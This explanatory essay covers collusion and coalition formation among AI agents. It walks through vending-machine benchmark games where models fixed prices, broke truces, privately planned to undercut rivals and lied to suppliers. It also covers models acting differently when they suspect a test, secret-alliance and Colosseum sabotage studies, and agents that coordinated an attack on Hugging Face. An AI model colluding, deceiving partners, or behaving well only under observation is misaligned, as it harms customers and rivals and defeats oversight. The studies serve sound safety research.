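- **Connecticut** restricted rent-setting software that uses competitors' confidential data, also from January 2026.

The California definition might cover four sellers who all show Claude their competitors' prices and ask it to set their own. But they would break the law only if they had also made an agreement or coerced someone, and the sellers in the experiments did neither. Their owners might not know that the sellers were keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it would not.

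Researchers have simulated rules that do not require proof of an agreement. Chica and colleagues (2024, described by Idowu and colleagues) penalised Q-learning programs whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. Instructions to language models have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to prompts telling it to avoid collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026, reviewed by Lee) found in an experiment that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but external enforcement did.

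## Language models running rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several language models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email their rivals to propose a high price, whereas the sellers in the pricing experiments could only charge one and wait for somebody to follow. They can also trade stock and send one another money, but each model's score depends only on its own bank balance.

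The Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. In the original, a model runs its vending machine alone, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for its spot. It has to find wholesalers, bargain with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

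The instructions for the solo test set profit and the bank balance as the main goal, and tell the model that only its balance after a year will count. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. The Arena lets the models collaborate and gives them a tool for reporting a rival's unfair behaviour. But according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report to the management in the July 2026 games got the same automatic reply and nothing happened afterwards. A model that fixed prices therefore faced no consequences except its rivals' reactions.

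### From a four-way cartel to none

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine in competition with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" In terms of the merge rule, four single agents joined in one step.

The coalition covered only prices. Opus 4.6 sent its partners to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22 to 75%.

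Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed sellers to discuss prices, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later noted that the other sellers had kept to the deal. In another case it warned a seller who had cut prices that it and a third seller had larger reserves and would outlast that seller in a price war. But it also turned down one chance to collude, reasoning that this was risky and probably against the rules.

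In June, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did, and Fable 5 still finished last. In other business simulations that the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even after adjusting for this, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

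In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered offering a competitor a price agreement, on the grounds that the deal could pass as "market stabilization".

The July games were between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. In an account by the Japanese site TechFeed, which drew on other press reports, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but cut its own price instead of reporting Sol. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5.

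Opus 5 then suggested that the sellers divide the products among themselves. It rejected another price floor because that might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, although the same law also covers agreements to divide a market. It also offered a truce in the price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable items.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke 2, and Kimi K3 broke 1. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned its truce with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. These counts don't measure how reliable each model was, because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break.

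Sol finished the July round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) wrongly gave Opus 5 a winning balance of $11,182, a figure from a different test. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes four games in which none of the models in its title colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

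All three models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, held back from price-fixing but lied in negotiations, telling a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had.

### What one cent buys

The July prices are enough to work out how tempting it was to break the agreement. Suppose 300 customers a week want the drink, always go to the cheapest machine, and divide evenly if the prices are equal.

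| Prices | Weekly profit of seller 1 | Weekly profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 |
| Seller 1 charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 |
| All three charge $1.51 | $1 | $1 |

A seller that cuts its price from $2.15 to $2.14 earns 64 cents per drink instead of 65 but sells 300 drinks instead of 100, so it earns almost three times as much in total.

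The simulation is less extreme. Andon Labs writes that Arena customers "almost always" pick the cheapest option, so some don't. Sales also depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week, and a machine can run out of stock. The September balances suggest that one seller could not take the whole market. The three models ended with $26,554 between them, while the best of them averaged $14,428 when it had a location to itself. Either the shared site has more customers, or one machine cannot serve everyone who would buy.

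But sellers still have a reason to undercut each other. A seller who cuts the price by one cent needs only 102 customers instead of 100 to come out ahead, so even a slight customer preference for the cheaper machine makes the cut profitable.

The rivals' response matters far more. If they match the cut, each seller again gets a third of the sales at a price one cent lower, which costs each of them only a dollar a week. But then any seller can cut again, and nothing in the example stops the price from falling to $1.51, where another one-cent cut would leave no profit. Fable 5 called such contests "penny wars" when it considered proposing a price agreement.

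Together, the three sellers earn $195 a week at the agreed price and $3 at the bottom of a price war, so they have a strong incentive to merge. But two of them gain almost nothing by merging without the third, who can charge a cent less and take all the customers. A cartel therefore has to include every seller at the site, as the February one did. This may be why, when one seller cut prices, Opus 4.8 threatened that seller instead of continuing the cartel with its other partner.

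### Promises that nobody could enforce

Sol's offer of a price floor was what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. If rivals expect a seller to undercut any floor it proposes, the proposal gives them no reason to raise their prices. Sol could gain from breaking its word only if its rivals believed the offer, at least for a while.

Repeated contact can make such a promise credible, as it does for firms. A seller in the example gains $127 in the week it cheats. If the others respond by permanently cutting the price to $1.51, the seller loses $64 in every later week, so two weeks of punishment cancel the gain. Early in the year, a seller that expects a quick and lasting response should therefore keep to the agreement.

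The Arena differs from an ordinary market, though, because everyone knows when it will end. On the last day, no seller has to fear punishment, so all should undercut. But if the agreement is certain to fail on the last day, keeping to it the day before brings no reward either. The same applies to each earlier day, back to the first. This reasoning, which economists call *backward induction*, predicts that sellers who know one another to be perfectly rational won't keep a price agreement for even a day.

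The models did not behave like such sellers. Opus 4.8 recorded an agreement that held, while Sol proposed one and immediately broke it.

A model's goal also affects whether it has a reason to keep an agreement. TechRepublic describes the task as making more money than the other models, although Andon Labs scores each balance separately. A model whose only goal is to finish first gains nothing from a cartel that benefits all three sellers equally, because the ranking stays the same, but it can gain from a truce that it breaks at the right moment. Some of the broken truces may therefore reflect the goal of finishing first rather than a failure to work out what was profitable.

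Some models also looked for ways to control their rivals by supplying them. Without being told to, Opus 5 set up a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A seller that controls its rival's stock can stop deliveries when the rival cuts prices. Of all the arrangements the models tried, this comes closest to a binding agreement, because the seller can punish the rival without a court or a price war. The threat would fail once the rival found another wholesaler.

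The models could also have used deposits to enforce an agreement, because the Arena lets them pay one another. Each seller could have paid a partner a deposit that it would lose for undercutting. But nothing would have stopped the partner from keeping the deposit regardless. Usually an outsider holds the money to prevent this, but the only outsider with any authority was a management that never responded.

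It is unclear whether the July agreements increased any model's earnings. A rough check is to compare what each model earned in the Arena with what it earned when it had no competitors at its location.

| Model | Arena games | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Arena as share of solo balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
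| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

The September models, which did not collude, kept about as much of their solo balance as the July models, which agreed on price floors and truces. This comparison is inconclusive because much else changed between the two rounds, including the models and how well they bargained with suppliers. But the result is roughly what one would expect if the July agreements broke down too quickly to raise prices for long.

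### Sellers who can message each other in an auction

Because email is part of the Arena's design, its results can't show how much of the price-fixing depended on email. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested the effect of communication by comparing sellers who could send messages with sellers who could not.

In a *continuous double auction*, buyers post the prices they are willing to pay and sellers post the prices they will accept. A trade happens when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price, and in this experiment the trade price was the average of the two. Language models played both the buyers and the sellers. Each model could save one new note per round to a permanent memory, and in the basic set-up each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

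Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to one another. Groups of sellers that ran on different models were not always less prone to collude than groups that shared one. Lee found much the same among sellers who could not communicate.

An auction of this kind gives sellers less control over the price than a vending machine does. Suppose a buyer bids 100 and a seller asks 80, and they trade at the midpoint, 90. If the sellers agree to ask 96 instead, the asking price rises by 16 but the trading price rises by only 8, to 98. The buyer can also bid less next time, and a bid below 96 would mean no sale. The Arena's simulated customers can buy elsewhere or not at all, but they cannot bargain.

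Messages can help sellers agree on a price, which groups of five silent sellers seemed unable to do in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but they don't make it less profitable to undercut that price. In most auctions the lowest asking price trades first, so a seller who asks for slightly less than the agreed amount moves to the front of the queue. Because of the averaging, a cut of one cent lowers the price the seller receives by only half a cent.

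### Few games, and models that suspect a test

Andon Labs ran only a few Arena games with each set of models, so a result may not reflect a fixed trait of the model. GPT-5.5 refused every offer in the five June runs, but it had joined price cartels in earlier games against Opus 4.7. The difference between 9 cartels in 12 runs and 4 in 12 could also be due to chance. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten.

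Opus 5 formed cartels in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four, a difference that is much harder to attribute to luck. But the two models also had different rivals. Opus 5 played against Sol, which proposed a price floor itself, while Opus 5.5's rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, took no part in any collusion. Because a cartel needs at least one willing partner, Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals are better evidence of a change in the model than the absence of cartels.

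Many of the models also suspected that the business was not real. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time", and Fable 5 argued that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may collude more readily than it would in a real shop. Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, is not reassured by this. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has shown that AI models reliably can.

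A model can also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

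Opus 5.5 might likewise have refused to collude because it thought somebody was checking. Anthropic's own audits, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, provide some evidence against this. Investigators found signs in the models' internal activity that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Despite these similar rates, Opus 5 colluded in every Arena game and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the audits used other tasks, and the models may have had different ideas about what the Arena was testing.

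Fable 5.2 went further and recognised the solo test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

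When it released Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Five days later, the press reported on the July Arena games. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's standard audits do not combine a profit target with competitors and a management that ignores complaints. Companies that let AI agents set their prices may well create the same conditions, and their agents will have less reason to suspect a test.

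## Language models choosing teammates and allies

In the vending games, each model had only two or three rivals, and a price cartel needed nearly all of them. In a larger group, an agent has to decide whom to approach, and the agent it approaches has to decide whether to accept. Coalition theory is largely about these two decisions, and AI agents have made both in several experiments.

The first such agents learned by trial and error. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents to form teams and agree on how to divide a reward. Each agent had a weight, and a team won the reward if its combined weight reached a quota. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2 and the quota is 5, any two agents can win, so all three have equal bargaining power and a Shapley value of a third of the reward. The trained agents beat hand-written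 bots, and their deals were consistent with the fair divisions that cooperative game theory predicts.

Those agents had practised the same kind of game many times, and their deals were binding. Language models usually have neither advantage. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes several later systems that used language models for part of the process. Hua and colleagues had models estimate what each member of a fixed team contributed. Briman and colleagues had a model draft compromises around which coalitions could form, and Kulkarni and colleagues used models to detect alliances in the board game Diplomacy. The models did not choose their own teams in any of these systems, so Guo and colleagues set up an experiment in which they did.

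### Six agents pick their teams

The six agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, in versions from 2024. They answered questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its team or move, and one agent could then move. An episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, 2,400 in all.

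They treated this as a hedonic game, in which an agent cares only about who is on its own team. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three skills. A team's score for a skill was that of its best member, and larger teams paid more for coordination:

v(S) = average of the team's three best scores − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

where |S| is the number of members. The members shared v(S) equally.

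The researchers mainly measured how often an episode ended in a Nash-stable partition, in which no agent would rather join another team or be alone. They also measured how often an agent gave the same answer when asked the same question about two teams again.

| How the agents chose | Episodes counted as stable | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – |
| Plain question | 41.8% | 64% |
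| Joining whichever team pays most at once | 52.1% | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several attempts at reasoning, then a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured questions about teams | 73.2% | 86% |

The structured prompt had each agent assess each team's skills, the gaps that members could fill for one another, the likely performance and the overhead of coordination. With this prompt, all-Claude teams were stable most often (81.2%) and all-Llama teams least often (62.3%).

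Guo and colleagues also prove that a Nash-stable partition exists under certain conditions. One condition is that an agent's *error margin*, the payoff difference below which it cannot reliably pick the better team, must be less than half the smallest difference between any two payoffs it could get. They put that smallest difference at about 0.08, so the margin would have to be below about 0.04. They measured margins of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, so, as they acknowledge, the theorem does not cover the models they tested.

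Even the 0.08 figure does not follow from the published scores. The formula gives the first GPT-4 agent 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 in a pair with the first Claude agent. That difference of 0.003 would require an error margin below 0.002.

### Checking the teams against the formula

Readers can calculate which partitions are stable from the skill scores. The first GPT-4 agent scores 0.68 in mathematics, 0.73 in facts and 0.76 in logic, an average of 0.723. Subtracting 0.15 for coordination leaves it with 0.573 when it works alone. Its best partner is a Claude agent with scores of 0.59, 0.81 and 0.71. Taking the higher score in each subject gives the pair 0.68, 0.81 and 0.76, an average of 0.75. Subtracting 0.369 for coordination leaves the pair with 0.381, or 0.19 each.

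| Team | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Best pair | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Best trio | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Any four | at most 0.76 | 0.91 | below zero |

Every agent gets at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.19 in a team. Because an agent can always leave its team to be alone, the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which all six agents are alone.

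The other tests give the same result. The six agents are worth a total of 3.29 alone, while three pairs could be worth at most 1.14. Since every possible team is worth less than its members separately, the all-alone partition is also D_c-stable, and every run of merges and splits would end there.

The agents' errors are too small to explain why they formed teams. An agent loses at least 0.33 by moving from being alone to being in a team, and the largest error margin is 0.22. By the researchers' definition, even the Llama agents should have recognised that they were better off alone.

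But the average team in the main experiment had about two members. In one episode the paper presents as a success, the first GPT-4 agent started alone and joined a pair because its skill in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. The agents then settled into a partition that the researchers counted as stable. According to the formula, joining the pair cut the agent's payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

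The result for random teams also suggests that something is wrong. Six agents can be divided into teams in 203 ways, and only one of these is stable by the formula. If all were equally likely, random teams would be stable about 0.5% of the time, not 28.3%. Agents that always joined the team with the highest payoff would leave their teams one by one until everyone was alone, which is the stable arrangement, so their rate should have been 100% instead of 52.1%.

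The researchers' test for stability explains this. They asked each agent three times whether it would prefer another team or being alone, and took the majority answer. They counted the partition as stable if no agent chose to move, without comparing payoffs.

None of the paper's appendices covers the all-alone partition. The closest is an example with a strong agent and a weak one, in which no partition is stable because the weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving. According to the appendix, this doesn't happen in the main experiment because each agent brings enough new skill to its team. By the formula, though, no agent brings enough, and even the best pair is worth only 0.38, compared with 1.13 for its two members separately.

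Another appendix varies the coordination cost, but no change in that cost would make the agents team up. Even at zero cost, the best pair would share 0.75, or 0.375 each, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone. The equal split is enough to keep the agents apart, because it divides a team's accuracy as if it were money. The worked example in the main text obscures this because it compares a pair, at 0.10 per member, with a trio, at 0.02, and leaves out working alone, which would give each agent about 0.3.

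### What the stability rates measure

The rates therefore show how often six models reached an arrangement that none of them said it wanted to leave. This is still useful because somebody who runs a team of agents may care more about whether the agents keep switching teams than about whether they have found the best one. But the rates provide little evidence about whether the models recognise their own interests, which the Nash test is meant to measure.

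The models may also have estimated a team's value more accurately than the formula did. Under the structured prompt, they had to estimate performance and coordination costs themselves, and their training data probably contains far more about the benefits of teamwork than about the benefits of working alone. Mixed teams answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 68 to 76% for teams of a single model. Cooperation may have helped, but the results do not include the comparison that would settle this, with all six agents answering alone.

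The more consistently agents answered, the more often the researchers counted their partitions as stable, a finding that does not depend on the formula. The relationship was almost linear across the five conditions with data on consistency. When the models' *temperature* was raised from 0 to 1, which makes their output more random, consistency fell from 86% to 51% and stability from 73% to 42%.

Coalition theory predicts a link between consistent preferences and stable teams. Apt and Witzel's proof that merges and splits must end relies on agents never returning to a partition they have already rejected. An agent that changes its preference between two teams when asked again can keep switching between them indefinitely. In one episode with plain prompts, a GPT-4 agent kept joining and leaving the same team. It gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time.

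Small inconsistencies add up because stability requires every agent to be content at once. Guo and colleagues estimate that an episode involves about five close decisions and ten easy ones. If an agent makes each close decision consistently 86% of the time, all five are consistent only 47% of the time. Allowing for occasional errors in the easy decisions lowers this to 38%.

They derive from this a lower bound of 35% on the stability rate, and the observed rate of 73.2% is well above it. However, the calculation includes a factor of 0.90 that they estimated from the same experiment. Their theory guarantees only 0.38 for this factor, which would lower the bound to about 14%. A bound this low is easy to exceed, so the result does little to confirm the theory.

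Larger groups settled less often, with stability falling from 82% for four agents to 57% for ten. Groups of ten needed an average of 28 rounds, close to the limit of 30, so some might have settled with more time. The trend still suggests that inconsistent agents will find it harder to form lasting coalitions as their number grows, even if cooperation would benefit all of them.

### Alliances that need a partner's consent

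The agents in that experiment could join a team without its permission, but Zeng and Rudzicz required both partners to agree to an alliance. They offered a model a secret tool that it could use only with a partner. If the model accepted, it named another player, who could then accept or refuse the invitation.

This is close to a merge of two single agents under the Pareto standard, since neither can be made to join. Outsiders have no say, as in the merge rule. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave both partners strategic hints. The basic offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

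Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted all 4,000 offers they received. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer.

Accepting the tool didn't guarantee an alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, and Claude refused every invitation. When the tool was the strategic hints, GPT-4.1 chose Claude 97% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 95% of the time, so only 3% and 5% of their attempts produced an alliance. With the message channel, 30% and 23% of their attempts did. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1, which always agreed, so almost all of its attempts succeeded.

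GPT-4.1 appears to have chosen a partner for its capability without considering whether it would agree. In one explanation, it described Claude as "likely to be logical and strategic". The merge rule assumes that agents know which mergers their partners would accept, but these models did not have this information. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a single model's refusal can block most of the alliances that others seek, so the safety of a group depends on its composition.

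That protection may not last if agents can approach another partner after a refusal. In the experiment, a refusal ended the attempt. But GPT-4.1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all accepted every invitation under the basic offer, so any of them could have formed an alliance by approaching a second partner. If they kept looking for partners, as agents do under the merge rule, they could still ally against a single model that refused.

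### The same alliance in different words

Zeng and Rudzicz also varied how they described the tools. The neutral version still offered private access with one partner, but didn't call the tool unfair or mention fighting the other players. Under this wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision about the message channel, and newer models responded in much the same way.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
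|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

To test whether models simply accept anything described in neutral terms, the researchers used similar wording to offer harmless tools that were available to every player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B accepted these at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted the secret tools, so general compliance does not explain the change in their choices.

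No single word explains the models' choices either. When the researchers removed only the statement that the tool was unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused every offer, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the hints 86% of the time. When they added an ethical warning, the larger models that had accepted nearly every basic offer accepted between 0 and 16% in most cases, although one of them, Mixtral, accepted the hints about half the time when the warning also mentioned penalties.

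The models' choices also depended on their instructions. The basic prompt told players to maximise their points and chances of survival. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted the message channel every time. The scoring rules were the same in both versions, so a player who cared only about points should have made the same choice in both.

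GPT-4.1 mentioned the unfairness in 90% of its explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 87.5% of its explanations for refusing, so failure to notice the unfairness does not explain which models accepted. GPT-4.1 usually went on to argue that the alliance would help it win. These explanations may not reflect how the models decided, but they show that a model can describe an alliance as unfair and join it anyway.

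Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for coalition theory than inconsistency. If an agent chooses at random when two teams are nearly equal, its errors should matter less when the difference in payoff is large. But a model that responds to wording can be consistent under each wording and still reverse its choice when the wording changes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the channel.

The value function could depend on the wording of the offer, but it would then predict only the answers to offers already tested. Sensitivity to wording also gives whoever writes the offer considerable influence over which coalitions form. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) describes a similar problem in auctions. Standard truthful auctions, which give each bidder a reason to report its real valuation, fail for language models whose valuation depends on the prompt.

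### What allies and outsiders earned

Zeng and Rudzicz measured the value of the alliances in two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples for points, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five turns.

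Only the four smallest models took part, and each condition had three series of games. The table gives the average score per game before and after the alliance formed.

| Game and tool | Members before | Members after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33 | 31.80 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88 | 21.89 | 2.36 | 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
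| Cleanup, hints | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the members gained a great deal because they challenged each other less often, 31% of the time with the message channel instead of 98%. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge. This may not have been entirely their own idea, because the invitation to share the hints included a request that the partner commit to never challenging the sender, and the invitation to the channel used the same template.

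The outsiders' scores barely changed, which is possible because the game has no fixed total of points. A player earns two points for letting an honest play pass and two more for getting rid of all its cards without a challenge, so two players who leave each other alone can both score more. Outsiders still lose in one sense, since the player with the most points wins.

Weak collusion requires every member to gain and every victim to lose. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the Liar's Bar alliances meet this definition because outsiders averaged 3.06 points after the channel opened, compared with 3.89 in the same period of games without any tool. But the outsiders in the channel games had averaged only 2.99 before the alliance existed, so the gap predates the alliance and is weak evidence that the alliance hurt them.

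In Cleanup, by contrast, the outsiders lost almost everything, but the members did not gain significantly. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the members' cumulative scores rose above those of the same players in games without a tool. But with the message channel, the members averaged 5.87 points after the alliance formed, slightly less than the 5.96 those players averaged over the same period without the channel. Members who received hints averaged 6.61, compared with 5.62 without them, but they had also been ahead before they received the hints.

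The message-channel alliance also halved the average score across all four players. Before it formed, the future outsiders spent 31% of their actions cleaning the river, which kept the apples growing, while the future members spent 3%. Afterwards the outsiders hardly cleaned at all, apparently because the pair had disabled them, and the members did not take over the work.

The pair earned less together than apart, so the merge rule would not have produced this alliance under the total-payoff or the Pareto standard. The small models do not seem to have calculated this loss. In one recorded game, allies stood next to apples they could have collected but waited to freeze an opponent. The prospect of an advantage over others was enough for them to join, even though the advantage brought them few or no extra points.

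### Pairs that did not choose each other

If models accept alliances so readily, they might also collude without being prompted when they have a private channel. Colosseum, by Nakamura and colleagues, tests this in teams that share a goal. In one task, agents with different skills divide up software jobs and try not to claim the same one. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, without suggesting that they collude. Because the researchers picked the pair, the test doesn't show whom an agent would choose as a partner.

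Nakamura and colleagues define collusion differently from most of the studies so far, as coordination by some agents that steers the team away from its shared goal. They measured the pair's actions by *regret*, which is how much an agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's, so it is positive if the pair made better choices for itself than the others did for themselves.

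The private channel raised the coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence of a tendency to collude, because if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show an increase by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three.

A better test in the appendix supports the same conclusion. Across all models, coalition advantage increased by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no increase or even a decrease. A follow-up with 50 runs found a significant increase for GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had picked that model because its first results showed a large effect, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

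The channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote. Another language model rated their messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It is less clear whether this rise indicates anything harmful. In one example from a private channel, an agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests another for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. On the simplest version of the rating scale, even a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

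Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone could read would have been a useful comparison.

The results were much stronger when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred. The collusion rating also rose by at least one point in 15 models, compared with two models without the instruction.

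Even then, agents that discussed colluding did not reliably act on it. Models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage, and the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. Pairs run by the model Kimi K2 planned to collude but gained little from it. To find out whether other agents had taken the best jobs first, the researchers let the pair choose before everyone else. The pair still did not do significantly better, although better options were available.

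When agents make plans but do not carry them out, the value function overstates what their coalition will earn. An observer who read only their messages would make the same mistake, but one who looked only at their actions could miss a pair that was trying to collude and might succeed under easier conditions.

### Members that control what others need

The makeup of a pair mattered more in Colosseum's hospital task. Most agents ran a department, such as radiology or surgery, and scheduled its patients. One agent, the *provisioner*, moved supplies between hospitals. The researchers told some of the agents to pursue a goal of their own and compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of departments only.

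Coalitions with the provisioner usually succeeded when told to benefit themselves without harming overall performance. Their regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.02 and 0.08 across both self-serving strategies tested. Departments without the provisioner had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32 when they tried to do the same unobtrusively. Coalitions with the provisioner were also better at sabotage. They raised the whole system's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, while departments alone raised it to between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model.

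The number of members is a poor guide to a coalition's strength in such a system. Suppose a provisioner and at least one of two departments can together gain 6, while the provisioner alone, or the departments without it, can gain nothing. The provisioner's Shapley value is 4 and each department's is 1. The only division in the core gives the provisioner all 6, because if either department received anything, the provisioner and the other department could do better without it.

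The departments in this example need the provisioner more than it needs either of them, so they would not protect the system by refusing to cooperate with each other. If the provisioner refused to cooperate, no profitable coalition could form. Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for agents in positions like the provisioner's. They also tested two general defences, monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, and both significantly reduced collusion.

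## The agents that joined forces in the Hugging Face attack

In the experiments so far, researchers gave the agents a communication channel, a partner or both. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on their own, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a group that grew much as coalition theory would predict. However, its members sometimes gave up more for the group than the theory can explain.

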